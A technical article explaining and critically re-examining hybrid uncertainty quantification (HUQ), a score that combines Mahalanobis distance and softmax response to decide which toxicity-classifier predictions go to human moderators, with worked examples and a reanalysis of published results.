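# Hybrid uncertainty quantification (HUQ): a score by Vazhentsev, Shelmanov and colleagues for text classifiers that can abstain

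## Classifiers that abstain, and two reasons for doubt

Hybrid uncertainty quantification (HUQ) is a score for deciding which of a text classifier's predictions a person should check. A typical use is a toxicity filter on a discussion site, which can remove each new comment, keep it, or send it to a human moderator. Mistakes by the filter can delete legitimate comments or leave abuse up. Moderators can settle the hard cases but have limited time, so the site needs to identify the comments the filter is most likely to misclassify.

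In *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks* (2023), Artem Vazhentsev, Artem Shelmanov and colleagues proposed a score that combines how ambiguous a text is with how much it differs from the training data. Shelmanov and Alexander Panchenko led the group, according to Vazhentsev and Khamadeev's article on the website of the research institute AIRI, *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification improved classification accuracy for ambiguous texts*. Toxicity detection was a suitable task for the score because people disagree about what is toxic. In many datasets, implicit or ambiguous toxicity can make up more than 90% of the texts labelled toxic.

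### Coverage and selective risk

Selective classification is classification in which the system may withhold some predictions and pass those inputs to a person or another procedure. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write such a system as a pair of functions. The first, $f$, is an ordinary classifier. The second, $g$, equals 1 where the system keeps the prediction and 0 where it abstains. In practice $g$ is usually just an uncertainty score with a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the classifier does not abstain, and selective risk is the average loss on those inputs:

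$$\text{coverage} = E[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}$$

Here $y$ is the true label, and the loss $\ell$ is normally 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Suppose a site's filter processes 1,000 comments and misjudges 90. The site sends the 200 most doubtful comments to moderators, and 66 of the 90 errors are among them. Coverage is 80%, and selective risk is 24 out of 800, or 3%, down from 9%. If the site had picked 200 comments at random, it would have caught about 18 errors and the risk would have stayed at about 9%.

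Geifman and El-Yaniv also showed how to set the threshold from a labelled sample so that the risk stays below a chosen target with high probability. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they guaranteed an error rate of at most 2% with probability 99.9% while covering almost 60% of the images. They counted a prediction as right if the true label was among the top five. The guarantee assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution as the sample, which is a strong assumption for online comments.

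### Measuring the order of rejection

A threshold fixes one trade-off between coverage and risk. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers add up the errors left at each level of coverage. The result is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AUC-RC), and a lower value is better. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) call it the foremost metric for selective classifiers.

Suppose five predictions are sorted from least to most uncertain, with 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and the sequence is 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. Keeping only the first one or two predictions leaves no errors, and keeping the first three leaves one. The running totals are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, and the area is their sum, 4. A worse uncertainty score might put the same predictions in the order 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The running totals are then 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, and the area is 9. The classifier makes two errors in both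 cases, so the area is larger only because the second score ranks those errors as less uncertain.

This matches the wording of Vazhentsev and colleagues, who define selective risk as the total loss of the remaining predictions, but it doesn't match their numbers. On ToxiGen, a toxicity dataset with about 900 test texts, their simplest baseline left 59.5 errors on average at 70% coverage and 134.5 at 95%. Summing running totals of that size over some 900 levels of coverage gives tens of thousands, but they report an area of 71. Their numbers fit if we first divide each running total by the number of predictions kept, which gives selective risk as Geifman and El-Yaniv define it. In the small example, the areas then become 0.98 and 3.57 instead of 4 and 9.

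The division can change which score wins. Compare the orders 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. By running totals the first is better, 6 against 7. By averages the second is better, 2.07 against 2.48, because a single mistake at the very front of the queue counts as a 100% error rate. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object to the usual area on this ground: it gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. They divide by the number of all inputs instead, which keeps the ordering that running totals give. In their benchmark of 13 confidence scores, the switch substantially changed the rankings on five of six datasets. So a small gap in AUC-RC between two scores may come down to how heavily one very confident mistake ought to count. (For a moderator, there's a case for counting it heavily, since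 nobody will ever look at that comment again.)

Raw areas from different datasets are not comparable. The sum grows with the number of test texts, and it also grows with the classifier's error rate, however well the score orders the errors. A normalised version puts random rejection at 0 and perfect rejection at 1:

$$\text{normalised AUC-RC} = \frac{A_{\text{random}} - A}{A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{perfect}}}$$

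With running totals, rejecting the five predictions at random gives an average area of 6, and the perfect order 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 gives 3. The first order above then scores (6 − 4)/(6 − 3), about 0.67, and the order 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 scores −1. Higher is better for this version. It measures how well the errors are ordered, not how many there are, so a weak classifier can still score well.

### Ambiguity and unfamiliarity

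One remark in ToxiGen says of an unnamed group that "the only reason they are so successful" is that they work harder than "us". It could be praise or politely worded resentment. The dataset labels it neutral, but the classifier predicted toxic. Sensible annotators could disagree about this text, and thousands more examples wouldn't settle the disagreement. Uncertainty that comes from such ambiguity, or from noise in the data, is called aleatoric uncertainty.

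Players of a new online game might coin an insult that occurs nowhere in the filter's training data. The text is not ambiguous, since any player would recognise the insult at once. The filter lacks examples of it, and a few dozen labelled ones might solve the problem. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned and is high for inputs unlike the training data. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, give a test for distinguishing epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. If you add the input to the training set and update the model, epistemic uncertainty about it falls but aleatoric uncertainty does not.

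Researchers call inputs like the new insult out-of-distribution. Vazhentsev and colleagues use the term both for inputs outside the training data and for inputs in regions where training data are sparse. They treat total uncertainty as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and they base their argument for a hybrid score on this. A filter makes mistakes because of both kinds of uncertainty, so a score that tracks only one will miss errors caused by the other.

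Aleatoric scores are nearly free. The last layer of a typical classifier, the softmax layer, gives each class $c$ a probability $p(c \mid x)$, and two common scores use nothing else. Softmax response (SR) is one minus the highest class probability, and entropy takes in the whole distribution:

$$U_{\text{SR}}(x) = 1 - \max_c p(c \mid x), \qquad U_{\text{Ent}}(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\log p(c \mid x)$$

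A comment with a 97% probability of being toxic has an SR of 0.03, and one with a 55% probability has an SR of 0.45. SR and entropy always put texts in the same order when there are two classes, but they can differ when there are three. For example, probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 give an SR of 0.50 and an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24 give a lower SR (0.48) but a higher entropy (1.03).

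Neither score is reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues found that different models trained on the same data could give the same unfamiliar input a low, high or intermediate softmax entropy. A filter can therefore give the new insult a 99% probability of being harmless, and SR will then put the comment at the back of the moderators' queue.

### Ensembles and their cost

If you have several models, you can use the variation between them to separate the two kinds of doubt. To build a deep ensemble, developers train several copies of a network separately, from different random starting points, and average their class probabilities. The entropy of the average splits into two parts. The aleatoric part is the mean entropy of the individual copies. The epistemic part is the remainder, which measures how far the copies differ from one another. If every copy gives a comment a 50% probability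 of being toxic, the epistemic part is zero and all the doubt is about the text. If half the copies give 99% and the other half 1%, the average is still 50%, but nearly all the doubt is epistemic.

Monte Carlo dropout imitates this with less computation. Dropout switches off a random part of the network, normally only during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on at prediction time, runs the same text through the network many times, and uses the variance of the results as the uncertainty score. Shelmanov's earlier work started from this method. In *How Certain is Your Transformer?*, Shelmanov, Tsymbalov and colleagues (2021) used it to find error-prone predictions of Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. He also co-authored *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2022), a broad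 comparison of uncertainty methods on text.

Both methods require a lot of computation. In the timings of Vazhentsev and colleagues, one model took 43 seconds to classify the test comments of the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, and an ensemble of five took 216. The ensemble also needs five times the training and storage. Monte Carlo dropout avoids the extra training but multiplies the computation for each prediction by the number of passes, and the extra passes may not improve the results. *The Art of Abstention* (Xin, Tang and colleagues, 2021) found that on language tasks dropout needed at least 20 passes to get results comparable to plain SR. Geifman and El-Yaniv had earlier found that on ImageNet, at 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with SR and more than 20% with dropout. An epistemic score from a single pass through a single model is clearly appealing for a site that must process every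 comment as it arrives.

### Distance and density in one model

Single-model epistemic scores use the network's internal representation of a text, a long list of numbers $h(x)$ usually taken from the layer before the output. Texts that the network handles alike lie close together in this space, so a text far from all the training texts is probably unfamiliar. The Mahalanobis distance (MD) measures how far $h(x)$ lies from the nearest class centre $\mu_c$, scaled by the spread of the training data:

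$$U_{\text{MD}}(x) = \min_c \,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes the spread and is the same for all classes. The formula gives the squared distance, which puts texts in the same order as the distance itself. Because the distance is scaled by the spread, a difference of two units from the centre adds 1 to the score in a direction where training texts have a standard deviation of 2, but 16 where the standard deviation is 0.5.

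Robust density estimation (RDE) refines this by compressing the representations to fewer dimensions, then estimating a separate spread for each class with a method that limits the influence of outliers. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) fits one bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution per class, weights each by how common the class is, and adds them up to get the density of training data around $h(x)$.

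Vazhentsev and colleagues print the density itself as DDU's uncertainty score, which has the wrong sign. Density is high where training texts are plentiful, so low density means high uncertainty. Used as printed, the formula would send the most familiar comments to the moderators first. Mukhoti and colleagues state that low density indicates high epistemic uncertainty, and *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty methods, correctly gives the score as the negative log-likelihood.

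SR and MD can disagree about a single text. The ToxiGen remark about the successful group had a higher SR than 85% of the test texts but a higher MD than only 42%, which fits a familiar kind of sentence whose meaning is disputed. For another text in the same dataset, a complaint that the American taxpayer pays for everything, the figures were 53% for SR and 91% for MD. The classifier labelled that text correctly, so it can be right about an unfamiliar text.

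### The closest predecessor

HUQ was not the first method to treat familiar and unfamiliar inputs differently. DDU, in the form that Mukhoti and colleagues gave it, already had two parts: feature density to tell whether an input is familiar, and softmax entropy to tell whether a familiar input is ambiguous. Where the density is low, they advise against trusting the prediction at all. (What Vazhentsev and colleagues call DDU in their comparisons is the density part alone.)

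The evidence for the split came from images. In one experiment, Mukhoti and colleagues had a model choose which handwritten digits to have labelled next, from a pool of 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. The model reached 70% accuracy with 240 labelled images when it chose by density, but never passed 50% when it chose by softmax entropy, because ambiguous digits have high entropy and a model learns little from them. On a standard test of telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones, density gave the unfamiliar image of a pair the higher uncertainty 97.9% of the time, compared with 97.7% for an ensemble of five models and 94.4% for softmax entropy.

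These results depend on how the network represents its inputs. An ordinary network may represent an unfamiliar input in almost the same way as familiar ones, in which case no density estimate can tell them apart. To prevent this, Mukhoti and colleagues use an architecture that preserves differences between inputs, along with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances. Vazhentsev and colleagues applied spectral normalisation to only one layer of their text classifiers.

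Vazhentsev and colleagues objected to DDU partly because the work on it had dealt mostly with images and included no results for selective classification. They also objected that DDU uses density alone for inputs it flags as unfamiliar, although many of these are borderline, in regions where training data are thin but not absent. A classifier can still make meaningful predictions there, so its class probabilities may help identify which predictions are wrong. The group therefore wanted a score that would use both density and class probabilities.

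## How the hybrid score is computed, and how it was revised

HUQ combines an epistemic score (MD) with an aleatoric score (SR) because each can detect errors that the other misses. MD may fail to flag a familiar but ambiguous comment near the boundary between two classes, and SR may fail to flag an unfamiliar one.

Vazhentsev and colleagues illustrate the argument with "two moons", an artificial dataset in which points on a plane form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. With 2,000 training points, MD and RDE give high uncertainty to the empty space around the crescents but low uncertainty to the gap between them, where the classifier switches from one class to the other. SR and entropy are high in the gap but not in the empty space, while HUQ is high in both.

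### From scores to ranks

The algorithm first calculates an epistemic score $U_E$, such as MD, and an aleatoric score $U_A$, such as SR, for the text. With two classes, SR cannot exceed 0.5, while MD can be in the hundreds, so a plain sum would give MD nearly all the weight.

HUQ therefore replaces each score with its rank in a reference set $D$, where a higher rank means more uncertainty. If a comment's SR ranks 95th among 100 reference comments, then $R(U_A, D)$ is 95. Vazhentsev and Khamadeev contrast this with earlier hybrids, which added the raw values or used a threshold to choose between them. Ranking preserves the order each score produces, which is all that selective classification needs.

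Ranks discard how far apart scores are, so a comment slightly stranger than everything in the reference set gets the same top rank as one that is far stranger. A live site would also have to keep a fixed reference set, since a single new comment can't be ranked by itself.

### Three cases

Two thresholds sort the comments. A comment counts as in-distribution if its epistemic score is at most $\delta_{\min}$, and an in-distribution comment counts as ambiguous if its aleatoric score is above $\delta_{\max}$. Both thresholds come from the training data: $\delta_{\min}$ cuts off a chosen share of the most familiar training texts, and $\delta_{\max}$ a chosen share of the most ambiguous ones. The score is then

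$$U_{\text{HUQ}}(x) = \begin{cases} R(U_A, D_{\text{ID}}) & \text{familiar and clear} \\ R(U_A, D) & \text{familiar and ambiguous} \\ (1-\alpha)\,R(U_E, D) + \alpha\,R(U_A, D) & \text{not familiar} \end{cases}$$

Here $D_{\text{ID}}$ is the in-distribution part of the reference set, and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Vazhentsev and colleagues regard predictions on familiar, clear texts as the most trustworthy. They rank these texts only against $D_{\text{ID}}$, which keeps the scores low because a rank cannot exceed the size of the set. They consider familiar, ambiguous texts the most error-prone, so they give these texts their full aleatoric rank. All other texts get a weighted average of both ranks.

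Suppose the reference set has 100 comments, of which 10 are in-distribution. Let $\alpha$ be 0.5, and let a familiar comment count as ambiguous if its aleatoric rank is above 90. Four new comments arrive:

| Comment | Epistemic rank | Aleatoric rank | HUQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: an everyday remark | 5 | 40 (fourth among the 10) | 4 |
| B: a familiar phrase, either a joke or an insult | 5 | 95 | 95 |
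| C: a newly coined insult | 98 | 20 | 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 20 = 59 |
| D: an ambiguous remark in unfamiliar slang | 80 | 92 | 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 92 = 86 |

Moderators who start with the highest score will see B, D, C and A, in that order. B comes before D even though D is almost as ambiguous and much less familiar. Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025), who include some of HUQ's original authors, acknowledged this flaw two years later in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*. They wrote that familiar ambiguous inputs can get higher uncertainty than unfamiliar ones near the decision boundary.

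They also mentioned a problem with comparing ranks from different subsets. A's score of 4 is a position among 10 comments, while the other three scores come from ranks among 100. The score therefore jumps at the threshold. In the example, a familiar comment with an aleatoric rank of 90 scores at most 10, but one with a rank of 91 scores 91, so a tiny change in SR can move a comment from the back of the queue to near the front.

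### Tuning, and what is left of the three cases

Vazhentsev and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and the thresholds $\delta_{\min}$ and $\delta_{\max}$ by grid search on a held-out 20% of the training set, keeping the combination with the lowest AUC-RC. They tried $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They give the threshold ranges as 0% to 0.2% and 0.9% to 1.0%, but their plots show the same numbers as fractions, so they probably meant 0% to 20% and 90% to 100%.

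The plots also contain values that are not on the printed grid, such as 0.12 and 0.97. Three ToxiGen plots show $\delta_{\min}$ set to 0.12, 0.07 and 0.04 respectively. The authors tuned each trained copy of a model separately, so these plots may come from different copies. Either way, the best threshold does not look very stable.

If $\delta_{\min}$ is set to 0, a comment can count as in-distribution only if it is at least as close to a class centre as the closest training text, and almost no comment is that close. The first two cases then almost never apply, so HUQ becomes a weighted average of two ranks.

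This is the setting in several of the published plots of $\alpha$, which use MD with ELECTRA, a pre-trained Transformer. It appears for ParaDetox (toxic comments), SST-5 (film reviews) and Amazon (product reviews), with $\alpha$ at 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. For ImplicitHate and 20 News Groups, $\delta_{\max}$ is 1.0, which leaves almost no texts in the ambiguous case. Only three of the eight plots have a meaningful number of texts in each of the three cases.

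The authors found $\alpha$ to be the most valuable parameter and the thresholds less important, but they maintain that the best results need every component. The best $\alpha$ was between the two extremes on every dataset except ImplicitHate. Averaging the two ranks probably accounts for most of any gain from HUQ.

In the worked example, the plain average also removes the flaw. It gives D 86, C 59, B 50 and A 22.5.

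### HUQ-2

The 2025 revision drops the three cases and both thresholds, and uses one formula for every input. Writing $r_E$ and $r_A$ for the two ranks and $N$ for the number of inputs in the validation set, the score is

$$U_{\text{HUQ-2}}(x) = (1-\alpha)\,r_E^2\left(1 - \frac{r_A}{cN}\right) + \alpha\,r_A^2\left(1 - \frac{r_E}{cN}\right)$$

where tuning picks $c$ from 1, 2 and 3. Squaring favours inputs that are extreme in one respect. A comment ranked 50 on both scores would tie with B in a plain average, but with $c = 3$ it gets 2,083 to B's 4,446. The factors in brackets reduce each term as the other rank rises, and a larger $c$ makes that reduction milder. For familiar inputs $r_E$ is small, so the aleatoric term dominates, much as it did in the original.

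With $N = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the four comments now score as follows:

| Comment | $c = 3$ | $c = 2$ | $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 798 | 790 | 768 |
| B | 4,446 | 4,406 | 4,288 |
| C | 4,617 | 4,424 | 3,846 |
| D | 5,322 | 4,267 | 1,102 |

With $c = 3$ the revision works as intended, and D comes first. With $c = 2$ D is behind both B and C, and with $c = 1$ it is far behind them. This happens because each rank appears twice in the formula, so a higher rank raises the term where it is squared but shrinks the other term. At $c = 1$ a comment with the highest possible rank on both scores gets a hybrid score of zero, so moderators would see it last.

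Even $c = 3$ does not completely remove the original flaw. A comment exactly as ambiguous as B but less familiar, with an epistemic rank of 20 instead of 5, scores 4,348, which is below B. The score stays below B's until the epistemic rank reaches about 39.

These figures follow the formula as printed, and the code may differ. The same paper wrongly states that smaller entropy indicates a more uncertain prediction, so the formula may also contain a misprint. Tuning should also reject $c = 1$ wherever that value orders the validation errors badly. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested HUQ-2 on medical texts, where a badly ordered queue could have serious consequences.

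### Separating and adding the two uncertainties

Both versions assume that a classifier's uncertainty has two parts, that separate scores can measure them, and that combining the scores gives something close to the total. There is a good theoretical reason to want the total, which is the model's own estimate of its expected loss. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) prove that the expected area under the curve is smallest when inputs are ordered by expected loss, lowest first. This is because the first prediction counts at every level of coverage, while the last counts only at full coverage.

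They tested this on two tabular datasets with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. On both datasets, total uncertainty gave a lower, and therefore better, area than either component alone. On Covertype, where the task is to predict the type of forest from map data, the area was 0.204 with total uncertainty, 0.225 with aleatoric and 0.233 with epistemic. On Poker Hand, the corresponding areas were 0.156, 0.236 and 0.193.

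This supports HUQ's aim more than its method. When the loss is the error rate, the total uncertainty in these experiments is SR applied to an ensemble, that is, one minus the highest class probability after averaging over the models. It uses no density score or ranks, but it works only if the ensemble represents the learner's epistemic uncertainty reasonably well. A single network has no ensemble to average over, and Vazhentsev and colleagues argue for a similar reason that its SR mostly reflects aleatoric uncertainty. HUQ is best seen as a substitute for the total that takes less computation. Vazhentsev and colleagues do not derive the average of ranks from the probability of error.

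Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) also question the sum itself. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, which examines the entropy split used with ensembles, they ask of the aleatoric and epistemic parts, "What is the justification for simply adding them up?" They point out that the aleatoric part is only the model's estimate of the ambiguity, which depends on what the model has learned. A model that has seen no data should have maximum total and epistemic uncertainty. If the two measures share a scale, the aleatoric part must then be zero for the sum to hold, even for a comment on which people are evenly divided.

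In three of four cases in their experiments, the aleatoric estimate fell as the training set grew, even though more training images do not make a blurry test image clearer.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, applied the entropy split to twelve methods on ImageNet and found rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but they estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

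Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, likewise conclude that aleatoric and epistemic estimates often cannot be separated. They cite results in which aleatoric scores detected out-of-distribution inputs about as well as epistemic scores, and epistemic scores predicted annotator disagreement about as well as aleatoric scores.

De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues replied in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024). In the version revised in February 2026, they argue that correlated estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty don't prove that a method has failed to separate the two. If the true uncertainties are correlated in a dataset, good estimates of them must be too. Their test changes one uncertainty at a time. They shrink the training set to raise epistemic uncertainty, or scramble labels to raise aleatoric uncertainty, and then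 check whether the estimate of the other uncertainty changes.

For an ImageNet ensemble trained from scratch, the epistemic estimate passed, with a correlation of only 0.015 with the effect of label noise. The aleatoric estimate failed, with a correlation of 0.947 with the effect of training-set size. In an ensemble fine-tuned from a pre-trained network, each estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with the wrong kind of uncertainty. This result is a concern for HUQ because its classifiers are all fine-tuned from pre-trained networks.

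HUQ takes SR from the network's output and MD from its internal representation, instead of using the entropy split. This pairing has some support from Mucsányi and colleagues, who found a correlation of only 0.15 between MD and the uncertainty of a plain classifier and recommend building pairs of this kind.

However, a score can be nearly independent of SR and still be a poor guide to which predictions are wrong. They had tuned their MD to detect the same strength of image corruption that they tested it on, and its advantage disappeared when the corruption got stronger. DDU, which rests on a similar idea, was the worst of all the methods at detecting corrupted images. MD was also the weakest method at deciding when to abstain.

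The separation may also be less clear in text classifiers. A comment halfway between two class centres can be far from both, in which case ambiguity alone will give it a high MD. Vazhentsev and colleagues similarly say that RDE can help find the boundary between classes as well as unfamiliar inputs, because it estimates a separate spread for each class.

HUQ can still order a queue despite this overlap, because its two scores need to miss different errors but don't have to match the textbook definitions. Separating the two kinds of doubt cleanly matters more if a site wants to handle them differently. De Jong and colleagues argue that a person can help with an unfamiliar object in a photograph, but not with an object that is hidden from view. A moderator may be better placed than someone looking at a photograph, since they can often read the rest of the conversation.

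The third case of HUQ raises a further doubt because it uses SR on unfamiliar inputs. Valdenegro-Toro and Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found aleatoric estimates unreliable on out-of-distribution inputs. Mucsányi and colleagues found mixed evidence. On ImageNet, most uncertainty scores still detected wrong predictions almost as well when heavy corruption had cut accuracy below 25%. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image dataset, the scores got worse at detecting them as accuracy fell. So the case for keeping SR in the hybrid score depends on the data.

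### What the construction guarantees

The design of HUQ does guarantee one thing. The tuning grid includes $\delta_{\min} = 0$ with $\alpha$ at 0 or 1, and at those settings HUQ gives almost exactly the same order as MD or SR. The tuned score should therefore be at least about as good as either of them on the data used for tuning. That would be true even if one of the two scores were random noise, so a good result there is no evidence for the theory of two uncertainties. (HUQ-2, as printed, lacks even this guarantee, because at $\alpha = 1$ the epistemic rank still changes the order.)

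The guarantee doesn't extend to new comments. The two-moons example doesn't show how the score will perform on them, because that dataset was designed to contain both sources of error, while a real filter's errors may come almost entirely from one. The tuning data come from the training set, so they contain few of the unfamiliar comments that MD is meant to catch. An $\alpha$ that works well on the tuning data could give MD too little weight when the language on the site changes.

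## The 2023 experiments on eight datasets

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested HUQ on eight public datasets. They fine-tuned two Transformers, ELECTRA and BERT, with 110 million parameters each. Both models are tiny by 2026 standards, so the results may not carry over to classifiers built on large language models.

Five of the datasets are about toxicity: ParaDetox, ToxiGen, Jigsaw, Twitter and ImplicitHate. In ToxiGen and ImplicitHate, more than 95% of the hateful texts are implicit. The other three are 20 News Groups, SST-5 and Amazon. The task in 20 News Groups is to sort posts into 20 topics. SST-5 and Amazon contain reviews graded from very negative to very positive.

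To save computation, the authors trained on a random 10% of Amazon, ImplicitHate and Jigsaw and 20% of ParaDetox, which left only about 2,150 training texts for ImplicitHate. They also tested on 10% of ParaDetox, ImplicitHate and Jigsaw. They trained each network five times with different random seeds and reported the average and spread of the AUC-RC (lower is better).

### HUQ against its two components

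These are the results for ELECTRA on five of the datasets. The last column compares HUQ-MD with whichever of SR and MD did better.

| Dataset | SR | MD | HUQ-MD | Change in area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | 27.17 ± 4.95 | 11.82 ± 1.79 | 11.27 ± 2.27 | −4.7% |
| Jigsaw | 112.12 ± 17.39 | 100.99 ± 19.30 | 95.05 ± 11.22 | −5.9% |
| Twitter | 887 ± 17 | 913 ± 28 | 878 ± 16 | −1.0% |
| 20 News Groups | 433.44 ± 33.44 | 436.26 ± 31.58 | 383.24 ± 34.26 | −11.6% |
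| Amazon | 3,529 ± 62 | 4,693 ± 249 | 3,551 ± 57 | +0.6% |

On ParaDetox, HUQ cut the area by more than half compared with SR, but MD alone achieved nearly all of that reduction. 20 News Groups is the best case for HUQ, because SR and MD did about equally well and HUQ clearly beat both. On Amazon, MD was a third worse than SR, and HUQ roughly matched SR.

With MD as the epistemic score, HUQ beat both components on six of the eight datasets for both ELECTRA and BERT. With DDU, it did so on all eight for ELECTRA and five for BERT, and with RDE, on four for ELECTRA and six for BERT. Overall, HUQ won 35 of the 48 comparisons, lost 12 and tied one.

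The losses were small, the largest being 2.2% for HUQ-DDU with BERT on Jigsaw, where DDU alone had an area three times that of SR (224 against 73). The best practical argument for HUQ may be that a site can use it without knowing in advance whether SR or a density score will suit its comments, and rarely do much worse than with the better of the two.

The wins were often small too, and some of the published percentages make them look larger. Vazhentsev and colleagues report a 13.0% reduction on 20 News Groups for HUQ-MD with ELECTRA, but they divided the difference by HUQ's area. Dividing by the better component's area, as is usual for a reduction, gives 11.6%. They also describe HUQ-RDE's 5.0% gain over SR with BERT on ToxiGen as a big improvement, but RDE alone scored 72.68 and HUQ-RDE 72.60, so adding SR improved the result by 0.1%.

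Another comparison, on ToxiGen, seems to come from a single training run. The authors write that HUQ-MD beat MD by 10.6% and SR by 9.6%, based on a plot in which MD is worse than SR. In the average over five runs, MD is better than SR, and HUQ-MD beats MD by 3.8%.

### How much of the gain is noise

Vazhentsev and colleagues call many of the improvements significant but report no significance test. The gap between HUQ and the better component is larger than the spread across seeds of both scores in only 8 of the 35 wins. Six of those eight are on 20 News Groups and SST-5, neither of which is a toxicity dataset. The other two are HUQ-DDU with ELECTRA on ToxiGen and, narrowly, on Twitter.

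This criterion is rough and may be too strict. If the authors computed all the scores on the same five trained networks, HUQ could beat SR on each one even though both scores vary a lot between networks. Results for each network would show whether it did, but the authors published only the averages.

A check that the authors ran for another purpose also indicates how noisy the results are. They replaced SR with entropy and found a notable difference only on SST-5, where SR gave areas about 2% to 3% lower. On datasets with two classes, the swap should change nothing, since SR and entropy then rank texts in the same order. Yet on Jigsaw, which has two classes, HUQ-DDU with ELECTRA scored 110.12 with SR and 113.12 with entropy. The difference must come from something incidental, such as rounding or a different outcome of the tuning. Plain SR scored 112.12, between the two, so this difference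 determines whether HUQ does better or worse than plain SR.

### Ensembles, SelectiveNet and computing time

Vazhentsev and colleagues also compared HUQ with an ensemble of five networks. They found that some version of HUQ was usually the best method or second only to the ensemble, and that HUQ beat the ensemble on ParaDetox, 20 News Groups and SST-5. On ImplicitHate and Amazon, only the ensemble clearly beat SR. They show these results only in plots. The comparison favours HUQ a little, because they tested three versions of HUQ against one ensemble, and a site would have to choose its version before seeing the test results.

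The other competing method was SelectiveNet, a network with an extra output trained to decide which inputs to keep. It came from computer vision, and each model works for one fixed level of coverage. The authors compared it with SR, not with HUQ, on three datasets, and it did worse on all of them. On ParaDetox at 95% coverage, SelectiveNet left an average of 87 errors, compared with 43 for SR.

Some of the SelectiveNet results look like failed training. On 20 News Groups at 90% coverage, SelectiveNet left 2,147 errors on average, with a spread of 2,109, while SR left 801, with a spread of 26. One run in which the network learned nothing could produce the SelectiveNet figures. So the comparison may mainly show that SelectiveNet is hard to train on text.

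HUQ's clearest advantage over the ensemble is its speed. Vazhentsev, Shelmanov and colleagues say it adds less than 5% to SR's prediction time, but their timings show increases of 3% to 19% depending on the dataset, and 6.7% over all eight together. The increase was largest on 20 News Groups, where prediction took 22.1 seconds instead of 18.6, perhaps because MD has to measure the distance to 20 class centres. The discrepancy hardly matters in practice, since the ensemble added about 400%.

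### Does covariate shift explain the weak results?

HUQ barely helped on some datasets, and Vazhentsev and colleagues attribute this to covariate shift, a difference between the texts a model was trained on and those it is tested on. To measure the shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell training texts from test texts, using ELECTRA's internal representations. It can succeed only if the two sets differ. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of texts it labels "test" that are test texts) with recall (the share of test texts it labels correctly).

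HUQ-DDU's gains were smaller where F1 was higher. The authors report a rank correlation of 0.8 between the two, but recalculating it from their figures gives −0.8. They conclude that HUQ is unlikely to help when the shift is large. Vazhentsev and Khamadeev repeat this and name data with large shifts as a direction for future work.

There is a problem with the measure, because F1 depends on the relative sizes of the two sets. Suppose test texts make up a share $p$ of the total, and the classifier learns nothing and calls every text "test". Its recall is 1 and its precision is $p$, so

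$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

This is 0.67 when the sets are of equal size. If test texts are only a tenth of the total, a classifier that learns nothing will probably label everything "training" instead, which gives an F1 of 0. The next table lists the published F1 scores alongside the test shares implied by the sampling. The gains are those of HUQ-DDU with ELECTRA over the better component.

| Dataset | Test share | F1 | Gain |
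|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 9% | 0.00 | 10.0% |
| SST-5 | 11% | 0.00 | 3.8% |
| ParaDetox | 33% | 0.02 | 4.4% |
| 20 News Groups | 40% | 0.08 | 6.7% |
| ImplicitHate | 50% | 0.66 | 0.2% |
| Jigsaw | 50% | 0.69 | 1.8% |
| Amazon | 59% | 0.75 | 0.4% |
| Twitter | not stated | 0.35 | 1.9% |

Labeling every text "test" would give an F1 of 0.67 on ImplicitHate and Jigsaw and 0.74 on Amazon, almost exactly the published scores. The authors don't say whether they balanced the sets first, but an F1 of zero on ToxiGen and SST-5 suggests they did not. The supposed shift may therefore result largely from how they sampled the data.

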